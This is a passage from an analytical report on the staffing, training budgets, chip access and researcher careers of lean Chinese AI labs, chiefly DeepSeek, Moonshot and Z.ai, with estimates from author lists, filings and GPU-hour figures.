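The formula also assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the two samples. This was a minor problem for V3 and R1, but a larger one for two lists from 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 50 researchers and engineers alphabetically from Anyi Xu to Hui Zeng. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the September report on a smaller successor model, lists 83 in the same stretch, and 44 names appear in both. The formula gives 50 × 83 / 44, or about 94 people in that stretch.

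The estimate includes 11 people beyond the 83 on the later list, and they may not exist. Six people on the V4 list are missing from the later one. The formula counts them as staff who were still at DeepSeek but received no credit, and applies the same 12% omission rate to newcomers. If the six had resigned, the later list could be complete and the right answer would be 83. The formula estimates the population at the second date if people only join between the two samples, but its result is too high for both dates if people also leave.

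Capture-recapture is therefore of little use for estimating a lab's total staff. It is better at showing whether the lists name nearly everyone a lab tends to credit, as they did for DeepSeek in 2024. Comparing two lists name by name can also show turnover. Here, 39 of the 83 people on the later list were new, which is more informative than the estimate of N.

### Job advertisements, profiles and code

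Job advertisements are weak evidence of a lab's present size, because one advertisement can cover several posts and some posts stay empty. They become more useful when a lab states its growth as a ratio and another source gives the target. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026) reported that DeepSeek announced the plan on 25 June 2026. In September, an investor gave a target of 1,000 people for the year in *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). If the doubling was meant to bring the total to 1,000, DeepSeek had at most 500 staff beforehand. But the target comes from one unnamed person, and DeepSeek may have raised its plans between June and September.

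Job advertisements also show what kind of people a lab lacks. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) reports that DeepSeek opened about 150 posts on 8 September, all in engineering and none in AI research. Counting every new employee as a potential model trainer would have overestimated the growth of the core team.

Unlike author lists, profiles on professional networks can give job titles and dates. But people write their own profiles, often fail to update them, and could leave out a job on a secret project. LinkedIn also closed its last service in China in 2023.

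Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 DeepSeek authors, but ten of these listed no institutions. Those ten averaged only 4.4 publications each, so the gaps are mostly among junior people. OpenAlex also links DeepSeek authors to a fuel-cell manufacturer and a children's hospital in Boston. Some of these links probably come from other people with the same names, which is a serious problem for anyone tracing careers with the catalogue.

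Code repositories record who made each change and when, but these records are better for finding individual specialists than for measuring a lab's team. For an open-source project run in public, they are a good record of who did the work. Labs, however, publish only selected parts of their code, and they can upload a finished program from a single account. DeepSeek's matrix-multiplication library, for example, credits five people with writing that one tool, but we can't learn from those credits how many others collected data or ran the cluster.

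### Company filings and prospectuses

One advantage of filings over the other traces is that a company may face penalties for lying in them, but they still need careful reading. Epoch AI's database includes a 2016 tax form on which OpenAI, then a nonprofit, reported 52 employees. The form asked for everyone employed at any time in the calendar year, so the total includes anyone who left during the year.

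Chinese companies report each year to the business registry how many employees they insure under the social security system. Commercial databases republish these numbers, making them one of the few regular sources on private Chinese labs. Each number covers one legal entity, so counting DeepSeek's staff means adding up its companies in Hangzhou and Beijing. The total can still miss interns and staff insured by an employment agency, and it can include people who are on one company's books but work for a sister company. Yearly numbers are also a poor guide to a lab doubling in size within months.

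The best figures come from stock-market prospectuses, which give the number of employees on a stated date and usually divide them by function. Companies are legally responsible for what their prospectuses say, but few lean labs have gone public. Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported a staff of 883 in its prospectus, according to 凤凰网. The same article cites an outside estimate of about 1,000 for 2026.

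Estimating headcount from author lists may work for one lab but not another. A paper with as many authors as V3 would have named only 22% of Z.ai's 883 employees, while the same number of names may have covered most of DeepSeek, whose papers credited even the compliance staff. The estimate requires knowing what share of its staff a lab credits, and that share can be calculated only for a lab whose headcount is already known.

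### DeepSeek before its expansion

The figure of about 300 staff for DeepSeek in mid-2026 comes from social media posts, which are weak evidence on their own, but the author lists for V3 and V4 allow a rough check. On V3, 28 of the 150 researchers and engineers (19%) fall alphabetically from Anyi Xu to Hui Zeng. V4 lists 50 in that range, so if the share is the same, it has about 270 researchers and engineers in total. The samples are small, so the true number could easily be 60 higher or lower.

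V3 also lists 47 authors who worked only in annotation or business. With a group of the same size, V4 would have about 315 authors, including some who had already left. That fits a staff of about 300, as do the 356 people credited across seven papers, since they include past employees. A staff of 300 is also well under the limit of 500 implied by the hiring plans. The lab probably had 250 to 400 staff just before the expansion, with 300 as a sensible central estimate.

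The same calculation for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash gives about 440 researchers and engineers in September 2026, two-thirds more than for V4. Part of the increase could come from a more generous rule about whom to credit, but it is also consistent with a successful recruitment drive in June. In late October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) still described rapid growth. DeepSeek is therefore a suitable example of a small team only for its models up to V4.

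Moonshot is the better example of a lab that has stayed small. It had about 300 people in September 2026, according to 凤凰网, and did not add staff after the success of Kimi K3. That number is the outlet's own understanding, not a figure from a filing. If it is right, Moonshot had about a third of Z.ai's staff when it released a model four to six months behind the frontier.

These teams were therefore small in total staff, but the claim is weaker for the number of people who worked on a given model. Zegart and Johnston count 265 authors on the report that accompanied OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 set out to match. R1 had 194. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors outside Microsoft, compared with 197 for V3. On the published lists, DeepSeek's teams were about 70% as large as OpenAI's, though the real gap could be wider because OpenAI's lists may leave out more of the people whose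 work the models depended on.

Much of the difference in total staff probably comes from work that DeepSeek chose not to do. According to 凤凰网, Liang long considered post-training a job for big companies, and DeepSeek invested little in it. The company is now hiring to correct that, and also needs engineers to support its coding agent and the developers who use it. Its neglect of post-training may help explain why V4 Pro did well in mathematics but poorly on hacking and long software tasks, although a shortage of computing power could have had the same effect. A secret project would have no customers to support, so it could do without many of the people DeepSeek has been hiring, but it would still need post-training staff to make a model that was good at those practical tasks.

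## What the reported training budgets cover

DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for V3 is what it would cost to rent the chips for one training run. The figure is probably accurate, but the company's whole research effort cost far more, tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even the top of that range is a small fraction of what OpenAI spends. Lean labs therefore do have small budgets compared with the leaders, but $6 million is not enough to run one.

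### What the $5.576 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the cost into three stages and assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, and finished pretraining in under two months.

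Outsiders can check whether these numbers fit together. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the pretraining GPU-hours gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, about a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is an unremarkable utilization. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's total. Both checks rely on what DeepSeek disclosed about the training, so neither is fully independent. Anyone can count V3's parameters, but outsiders can't count the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many, the real cost would be about twice as high.

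Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that performed no better than V3, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times V3's total. Epoch AI puts Llama's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twelve times V3's, so Meta and DeepSeek got about the same amount of arithmetic out of each GPU-hour. DeepSeek's engineers did well to do this on chips with slower connections, but V3 took fewer GPU-hours mainly because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

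### What the sum leaves out

DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The same report describes some of these experiments, which tested 8-bit arithmetic, a new way of balancing work between V3's experts, and training the model to predict several tokens ahead. DeepSeek had also tried V3's two main design choices in V2, so part of V2's cost was research for V3.

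The post-training budget for DeepSeek's V3 is especially small, at 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by distilling a model from its own R1 series, and 5,000 GPU-hours are far too few to have created that model as well.

Failed runs added nothing to V3's training cost, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version during pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4's training error jumped repeatedly, and that returning to an earlier version did not stop the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek found two remedies that worked, but does not fully understand why they did.

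The total also leaves out the price of the cluster. At an assumed $30,000 per H800, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost $61 million, eleven times the reported budget. It also excludes salaries. At an assumed average of $150,000, the 150 researchers and engineers who worked on V3 would have cost over $22 million a year. Buying, cleaning and labelling data would add to this.

R1's reported budget is smaller than V3's because R1 started from V3's pretrained parameters. DeepSeek disclosed the budget in September 2025 in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in Nature. It was 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Most of that went to R1-Zero, an experimental model that also started from those parameters and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and 41,000 GPU-hours went to R1 itself. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. That total again excludes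 research, including trials on a 30-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek prepared with older A100 chips.

The R1 figure is believable because the Chinese lab MiniMax reported spending a similar amount, $0.53 million, on the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). R1 was cheap in part because DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. The Nature version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains that each software engineering attempt took too long to evaluate. Mathematics answers, by contrast, can be checked quickly. Training a model for long practical tasks, which lean labs' models still do badly, probably costs much more.

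### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek's papers show that it had at least 2,048 H800s and some A100s. The A100s probably came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, which had built a cluster of about 10,000 of them before the United States restricted their export.

Outside estimates are much higher. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost $944 million. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that month that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but SemiAnalysis thought that many of the chips were H20s, which are much slower at training. Neither published purchase records, so the matching totals may come from the same industry talk.

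If DeepSeek had only the 2,048 H800s and kept them busy all year, they would supply 18 million GPU-hours, worth $36 million at $2 an hour. That figure is almost certainly too low, since it leaves out the A100s and any chips that ran DeepSeek's chatbot. SemiAnalysis's two sums, spread over four years, come to about $640 million a year. This overstates the research budget because, by SemiAnalysis's account, High-Flyer shared the chips and used some of them for trading.

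The leading labs had far more compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and 1.7 million a year later. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. That is 25 times the high estimate for DeepSeek and over 400 times the low one. So even with the large uncertainty about DeepSeek's fleet, its budget was much smaller than OpenAI's.

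### A cheap run and a cheap research programme

Final runs are often cheap at the leading labs too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI infers a similar cost for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was probably over $6 billion, going by reports that it was just over 40% of OpenAI's. A final run like these would be only about 1% of that bill, which also covers serving customers and training other models.

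*Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in 2025, in 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. That is fewer GPU-hours than DeepSeek-V3 took. At DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $4 million, which would not have paid for OpenAI's research.

Most of a leading lab's research computing goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing the year before, with only a minority going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to testing ideas, practice runs at smaller scales and models that OpenAI never released. Cottier and colleagues had earlier estimated that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, which would put the total cost of computing for DeepSeek's V3 at $7 million to $22 million. The true ratio for DeepSeek could be higher, because a lab that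 makes its final run unusually efficient must do many experiments to find out how.

A group repeating a published recipe can skip many of the experiments, so $6 million is a reasonable starting point for its budget, although it would still have to learn whatever the recipe leaves out. Finding the recipe in the first place takes the budget of a research programme. The low cost of V3's training run is therefore better evidence that others could copy V3 cheaply than that they could have invented it cheaply.

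### Compute for newer models

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its pretraining took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3's. If DeepSeek got as much computation from each GPU-hour as it did with V3, pretraining would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Kimi K3's pretraining compute is harder to estimate because the number of training tokens is uncertain. The model has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot trained its earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 was trained on between 15.5 trillion tokens and V4 Pro's 33 trillion, its pretraining took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

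| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 | Rule of thumb |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | Rule of thumb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 | Rule of thumb |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 1–2 × 10²⁵ | 3–6 | Rule of thumb, assumed tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11 | Epoch AI, low precision |
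| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 19 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 140 | Epoch AI, high precision |

By these estimates, DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro with less than half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier. The comparison makes the lean labs look somewhat more efficient than they are, because the rule of thumb leaves out post-training. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model, which may have taken a lot of compute.

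Epoch's figures for closed models could also be too high. Epoch inferred the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6, presumably because DeepSeek got unusually good results from the compute it used. The method would also overestimate the compute of any closed lab that was equally efficient. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so there is no reliable way to compare V4 or K3 with their current American rivals.

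### Whether chips or people hold these labs back

Lean labs might be small because they cannot get enough chips, rather than because they lack people who could use more of them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The best evidence for this view comes from Moonshot. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rents the computing power it trains its models on and gives priority to overseas providers. On 19 November 2026, the United States began to require licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies obtain from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A week later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times,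 2026) reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said the company expected this gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Its staff and their know-how would be the same, so Moonshot evidently expects its access to chips to determine how quickly it can release models.

This is a forecast from unnamed people, and Chinese labs have an interest in blaming American policy for delays. Chips are also not the only obstacle, since the same article says Z.ai's next large model is late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation.

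Moonshot says in its Kimi blog that K3's design, data and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. By the estimate above, Moonshot also used three to seven times as much compute for K3, so the additional compute probably contributed at least as much as better methods did. The source of that compute is disputed. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. If Kratsios is right, K3 is weaker evidence that a lab can come close to the frontier with inferior hardware.

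Having plenty of chips did not put Meta or xAI ahead of labs that had fewer. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more AI chips than OpenAI rented, though it needed many of them for advertising and social media feeds. It still offered top researchers enormous pay to help it catch up, which suggests that it lacked more than chips. xAI used more compute for Grok-3 than Epoch has estimated for any other model in its list, and in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

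Chips therefore seem to limit how fast Moonshot and DeepSeek can move now that they have capable teams. This does not show that capable teams are common, because a chip shortage would slow an expert team whether the world had five of them or five hundred. To judge how common they are, we need to know how these two labs found people who could do the work.

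## DeepSeek's staff and where they learned the work

Most of DeepSeek's researchers seem to have learned to train large models at DeepSeek or its parent fund, High-Flyer, rather than at a leading lab, so the third premise probably holds for this company. But the people who built V3 and R1 were more experienced than the popular account suggests, and the main data on their careers contain serious errors.

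### What Liang says about hiring

In the popular account, young Chinese graduates who had never worked in a leading lab built V3 and R1. When R1 became famous in January 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, liked to hire young people and "bookworms", while American rivals poached top engineers.

Liang had described his hiring this way since DeepSeek began. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), a May interview, he said he filled core technical posts mainly with new graduates and people one or two years out of university. He granted that a company with short-term goals should hire experienced people, but thought ability, creativity and passion mattered more in the long run. A year later, an interviewer mentioned that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had credited DeepSeek's success to "inscrutable wizards". "There are no wizards," Liang answered, according to the translation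 in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the people behind V2 were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and a few who had graduated some years before, and that none had returned to China from overseas.

Liang Wenfeng said much the same at an investor meeting in May 2026. Royle (2026), in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, quotes him calling the company "a bunch of very ordinary people". 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese digest of the meeting's transcript, adds that he did not think his staff were better than other companies'. The transcript leaked through chat groups, and 虎嗅's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that software produced it from a recording and that DeepSeek has not confirmed it. However, 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek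 told them it was genuine.

Other evidence supports what Liang said about age. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese article, describes an analysis of 172 researchers who worked on the company's first three generations of models. More than 70% were under 30, and more than 70% had no doctorate. Before 2025, DeepSeek recruited new graduates and its own interns and almost never hired experienced professionals.

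DeepSeek still preferred young recruits after it became successful. *梁文锋不需要天才* (闫, 2026), a magazine report on the company's summer recruitment, describes its rejection of Li Bojie, a 34-year-old engineer whom Huawei had once hired under its "genius youth" scheme. Li had offers from several other AI companies, but DeepSeek turned him down after a second interview with someone he guessed was born around 1998 or later. A recruiter told the magazine that DeepSeek may regard long experience as baggage. By September this had changed, at least for engineers. Tao reports that the 150 posts DeepSeek opened that month were for people with two to ten years' experience. Liang's statements therefore describe how the company staffed its models up to V4 and may not apply to later ones.

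### What the Hoover studies found

The two Hoover Institution studies that counted DeepSeek's authors are also the most detailed check on this account. Zegart and Johnston looked up each author's past institutions in OpenAlex. Their June 2026 update covers seven papers instead of five and applies a stricter rule on whom to include.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
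| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team members with Chinese institutions only | 14 of the 28 with data | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | about 2,200 | 4,108 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. In the 2025 data, 197 of the 201 (98%) had at least one Chinese affiliation. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) gives this share as 89%, apparently by mistake. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes had links to 53 authors, more than any other organization, followed by Peking University with 21 and Tsinghua University with 16.

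Most stays in the United States were short. Of the 49 people in the 2025 data who had held an American affiliation, 31 held it for one year, nine for two to four years and nine for five years or more. Their affiliations covered 65 institutions in 26 states, with no more than three people at any one institution. In the 2026 data, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China.

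The share of authors with no known affiliation rose from 10% in the first study to 24%, or 85 people, in the second. The true share of authors with purely Chinese careers would be 41% if none of those 85 had one and 65% if all of them did. The upper part of that range seems more likely, because the authors with no known affiliation in 2025 were mostly junior and had had less time to work abroad.

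### What an affiliation can show

An affiliation with an American university is weak evidence that someone has trained a frontier model. Few universities have the chips to train one, and Zegart said in a July interview that some of the DeepSeek staff's stays were in medical or bioengineering programmes (Hoover Institution, 2025).

The first study's list of American institutions is more useful for testing the third premise, because it includes companies as well as universities. Google appears on it with one author, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear. This is good evidence that DeepSeek does not have a large group of former employees of these companies, but it cannot rule out one or two. OpenAlex takes affiliations from published papers, and a person could work at OpenAI for two years without publishing. By Luan's account, a couple of veterans might be enough to train the rest.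 But the Chinese press follows DeepSeek's researchers closely, so it would probably have noticed a senior person from OpenAI by now.

A career spent entirely in China could also include training by an American company. College Towns, a blog that looked up the education of R1's core contributors, found that Guo Daya did a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Guo learned to do research partly from Microsoft's staff, although the company was not training frontier models there. OpenAlex links Guo to Microsoft's British laboratory instead, so Guo's doctorate in China appears in the Hoover data as time spent in Britain.

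The study probably contains other mistakes like this one. It describes Liang as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but ChinaTalk's interviewer says he has always had a local background and studied at Zhejiang University. It says Zhenda Xie, another member of the Key Team, spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a scientific society for optics. It also lists Bingxuan Wang among those who went to the United States and stayed, although Wang co-wrote all five of DeepSeek's papers and later joined Tencent. The study records no link to China for four authors, even though they had just worked on a Chinese company's model.

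The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex has merged people who share a name. The publication counts also suggest this. Half the authors had at least 24 publications, and the average was 61. Those numbers are hard to believe for a group that included data annotators and compliance staff, and in which most researchers were under 30 and had no doctorate.

When a record merges two researchers with the same name, it can add foreign institutions to the career of someone who never left China, so the true share of purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 54%. It also combines their citations. Authors with merged records are therefore more likely to have both an American affiliation and a high citation count, which could partly explain why the 80 US-linked authors appear to be the most accomplished.

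The figures for the Key Team also look unreliable. The number of members with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10 in a year, though most of the people should be the same. A career can stop being purely Chinese only if the person goes abroad, so the fall probably reflects changes in the catalogue or in who counts as a member.

### Young but not green

Zegart and Johnston argue from citation counts that DeepSeek's staff were young but not "green". In 2025 the Key Team, which included only DeepSeek's longest-serving researchers, had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for everyone credited on OpenAI's o1. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's.

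Citations are also a poor measure of skill at training AI models. By early 2025, OpenAI's staff had trained GPT-4 and o1, while DeepSeek's researchers had trained nothing comparable before V3. If the Key Team still had more citations than the typical o1 author, citations must mostly reflect something else, such as how much a company lets its staff publish.

The rise since then is even less informative. The median citation count for all authors went from 249 to 681, which the Hoover Institution attributes partly to the attention that DeepSeek's 2025 work received. R1 has nearly 200 authors, and each gets credit for every citation of the paper, whether they designed the training or checked the data. A new graduate who helped a little with R1 could pass the old median from that paper alone.

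The claim that they were experienced is still right, for the simpler reason that they had gained experience at DeepSeek. The company started hiring for large models at the end of 2022 and released V3 two years later. In between, it published a 67-billion-parameter model and V2. The 31 people credited on all five papers had worked on both before V3. Many of them had joined as beginners, but by the end of 2024 they had up to two years of practice.

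### Learning by doing, or from a seasoned core

DeepSeek's bright newcomers could plausibly have become that good by learning from published papers and practice, or they could have been taught by a core of experienced engineers who had learned at High-Flyer.

Liang's explanation is close to the first. In 2023 he told Yu that large language models were based on published papers and code, so by the following year both big companies and startups would have their own. At DeepSeek, anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without asking permission. One of V2's main innovations, a form of attention that cuts the memory a model needs to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, began as a young researcher's side interest, and a team then spent months getting it to work. In the 2026 transcript, Liang says that research on step-by-step reasoning, the basis of R1, takes few chips and mostly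 needs ideas, so anyone could try it.

According to 虎嗅, he told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, about a tenth of what the American leaders had, and that its researchers were behind the Americans because they had fewer chances to experiment. If more experiments would close the gap, a group with enough chips could produce its own experts in a few years. ChinaTalk's editor makes a related point with the example of Sholto Douglas, who had been in the field for only a year and a half when a fellow researcher called him one of the most important people behind Google's Gemini. But Douglas was surrounded by Google's engineers while he learned, so his example fits just as well with the view that people learn the work from experienced colleagues.

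High-Flyer's computers are the first evidence that DeepSeek had an experienced core of staff. The fund had about 100 graphics cards in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, the year it founded an AI company. That company built a cluster of 1,100 cards for about 200 million yuan, and two years later built one of about 10,000 A100s for 1 billion yuan. When the machines outgrew commercial data centres, the fund built its own. According to 于, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips in 2023, and most of the others were large technology firms. So when DeepSeek began, High-Flyer's engineers already had years of practice at keeping thousands of chips working together, which few people in China could have had.

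Some of those engineers moved to DeepSeek. Liang said in 2023 that High-Flyer was lending staff to DeepSeek, which was short of people, and that many of the fund's original team had worked on AI. At least two of the 31 people in the Key Team came from High-Flyer, Liang himself and, according to labindex, Ruan Chong. It is unclear how many of the other 29 did. Industry insiders told ChinaTalk's interviewer that Liang was strong in both infrastructure and modelling, and labindex reports that he attends every team's meetings and acts much like an academic supervisor. A new graduate at DeepSeek therefore had experienced colleagues to learn from.

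People at High-Flyer could learn to run a large cluster and organize experiments on it, but nobody there could have taught them the lessons of earlier frontier training runs. The fund used its clusters for financial research and other machine learning. Liang admitted in 2023 that GPT-4 still held "many mysteries" for his team, which would study them while trying to replicate the model.

Both accounts are probably partly true, with High-Flyer supplying the engineering and DeepSeek's recruits working out most of the rest. The third premise holds under either account, because High-Flyer was not a leading AI lab. But the accounts differ on how easily others could do the same. If papers and practice were enough, any government with chips and good graduates could try, but if the years at High-Flyer were essential, a new group would first have to find or train people with similar experience. DeepSeek's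 two years from hiring to V3 would then understate the time a new group would need.

DeepSeek alone is also weak evidence against the low estimates of how many experts exist, because adding its whole Key Team to Luan's 150 would raise the total by only a fifth.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers went

Four well-known researchers have left DeepSeek for other companies, according to *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's staff turnover. All four belonged to the original Key Team.

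| Researcher | Known at DeepSeek for | New employer |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | V3 | Xiaomi, as head of its MiMo lab, November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | The first language model | Tencent, late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | Models that handle images | DeepRoute, a self-driving company, as chief scientist, January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | R1 | ByteDance, as one of the leaders of its work on agents, April 2026 |

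Some had left well before they started their new jobs. Luo had left by December 2024 and, according to labindex, Ruan left in early 2025. Wei Haoran, who led work on reading text from images, left in early 2026, also according to labindex.

*年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026), an article on AI companies' struggle to keep staff, reports that Xiaomi hired Luo for 10 million yuan a year (about $1.4 million), and repeats a rumour that ByteDance's total package for Guo came to nearly 100 million yuan. 万 believes rivals had hired people away from all four of DeepSeek's main technical lines. But V4's author list marks only ten of nearly 300 people as departed, and 冯 concludes that turnover among core researchers was not especially high.

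These offers are evidence that know-how lies partly in people. DeepSeek publishes its methods and its models' parameters, so ByteDance could have read about R1 for free. Its willingness to pay so much for Guo, one of R1's main authors, suggests that it thought the papers left out something valuable, though it may also have been paying for Guo's general talent or for a reputation that would help it recruit others. Liang also seems to think the papers are incomplete. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because its advantage lay in colleagues who "accumulate know-how", and that anyone copying a technology still needs time to build a team.

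It is unclear whether the new employers' models improved as a result. Any improvement would be hard to credit to one person, because the same companies were hiring from several places at once. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) reports that within a year, nearly 70 technical staff left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's main models. Nearly 30 of them joined one large Chinese company to work on AI infrastructure and data. Several leading members went to Tencent, where they filled gaps in computer vision and training engineering. If Tencent's models improved in 2026, Wang's arrival from DeepSeek would be only one of many possible causes. Guo's move is also recent, and its effect may not show until the next large model.

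DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, after losing all four, and the August version of V4 Pro was slightly closer to the frontier than the April one, so the remaining staff evidently knew enough to carry on. DeepSeek had been closest to the frontier with R1, when Wang, Ruan and Guo were still there, but the chip shortage alone could explain why it has lagged further behind since.

Liang nevertheless told investors that losing members of the team was his biggest risk, and that keeping it together was the one thing he could not compromise on. DeepSeek has since given share options to important and long-serving staff, and 冯 found few reports of departures after the company's first outside funding. Most of those who left have joined established firms or returned to universities, and almost none have founded companies, so DeepSeek's know-how has so far spread mainly to organizations that already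 had large AI teams.

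## Low-level systems engineering as the scarce skill

The engineers who had worked on High-Flyer's clusters knew how to make thousands of chips work together without wasting much computing time. Few people can do this as well as DeepSeek-V3 required, and without that skill the training run might have cost two to four times as much. But DeepSeek has since published much of the code, and a lab with plenty of chips can tolerate the waste, so lacking the skill is less of a barrier to training a large model than it was in 2024.

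### Why chips spend time waiting

V3 is much too big for the memory of one chip, so DeepSeek divided its 61 layers into 16 consecutive stages, each on a different set of chips. In most layers, it also spread 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers. During training, the results of each stage have to reach the next, and every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. After each batch of text, chips that hold copies of the same parameters also have to combine their adjustments. A chip costs as much when it is waiting for data as when it is calculating, and at $2 per GPU-hour, V3's 2,048 chips cost about $98,000 a day.

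Sending tokens to their experts causes the most trouble. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's chips would have needed about as much time to exchange data as to calculate. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, without optimization, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time in models like V3. DeepSeek's H800 chips made the problem worse. Export rules limited the links between chips in an H800 server to 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025).

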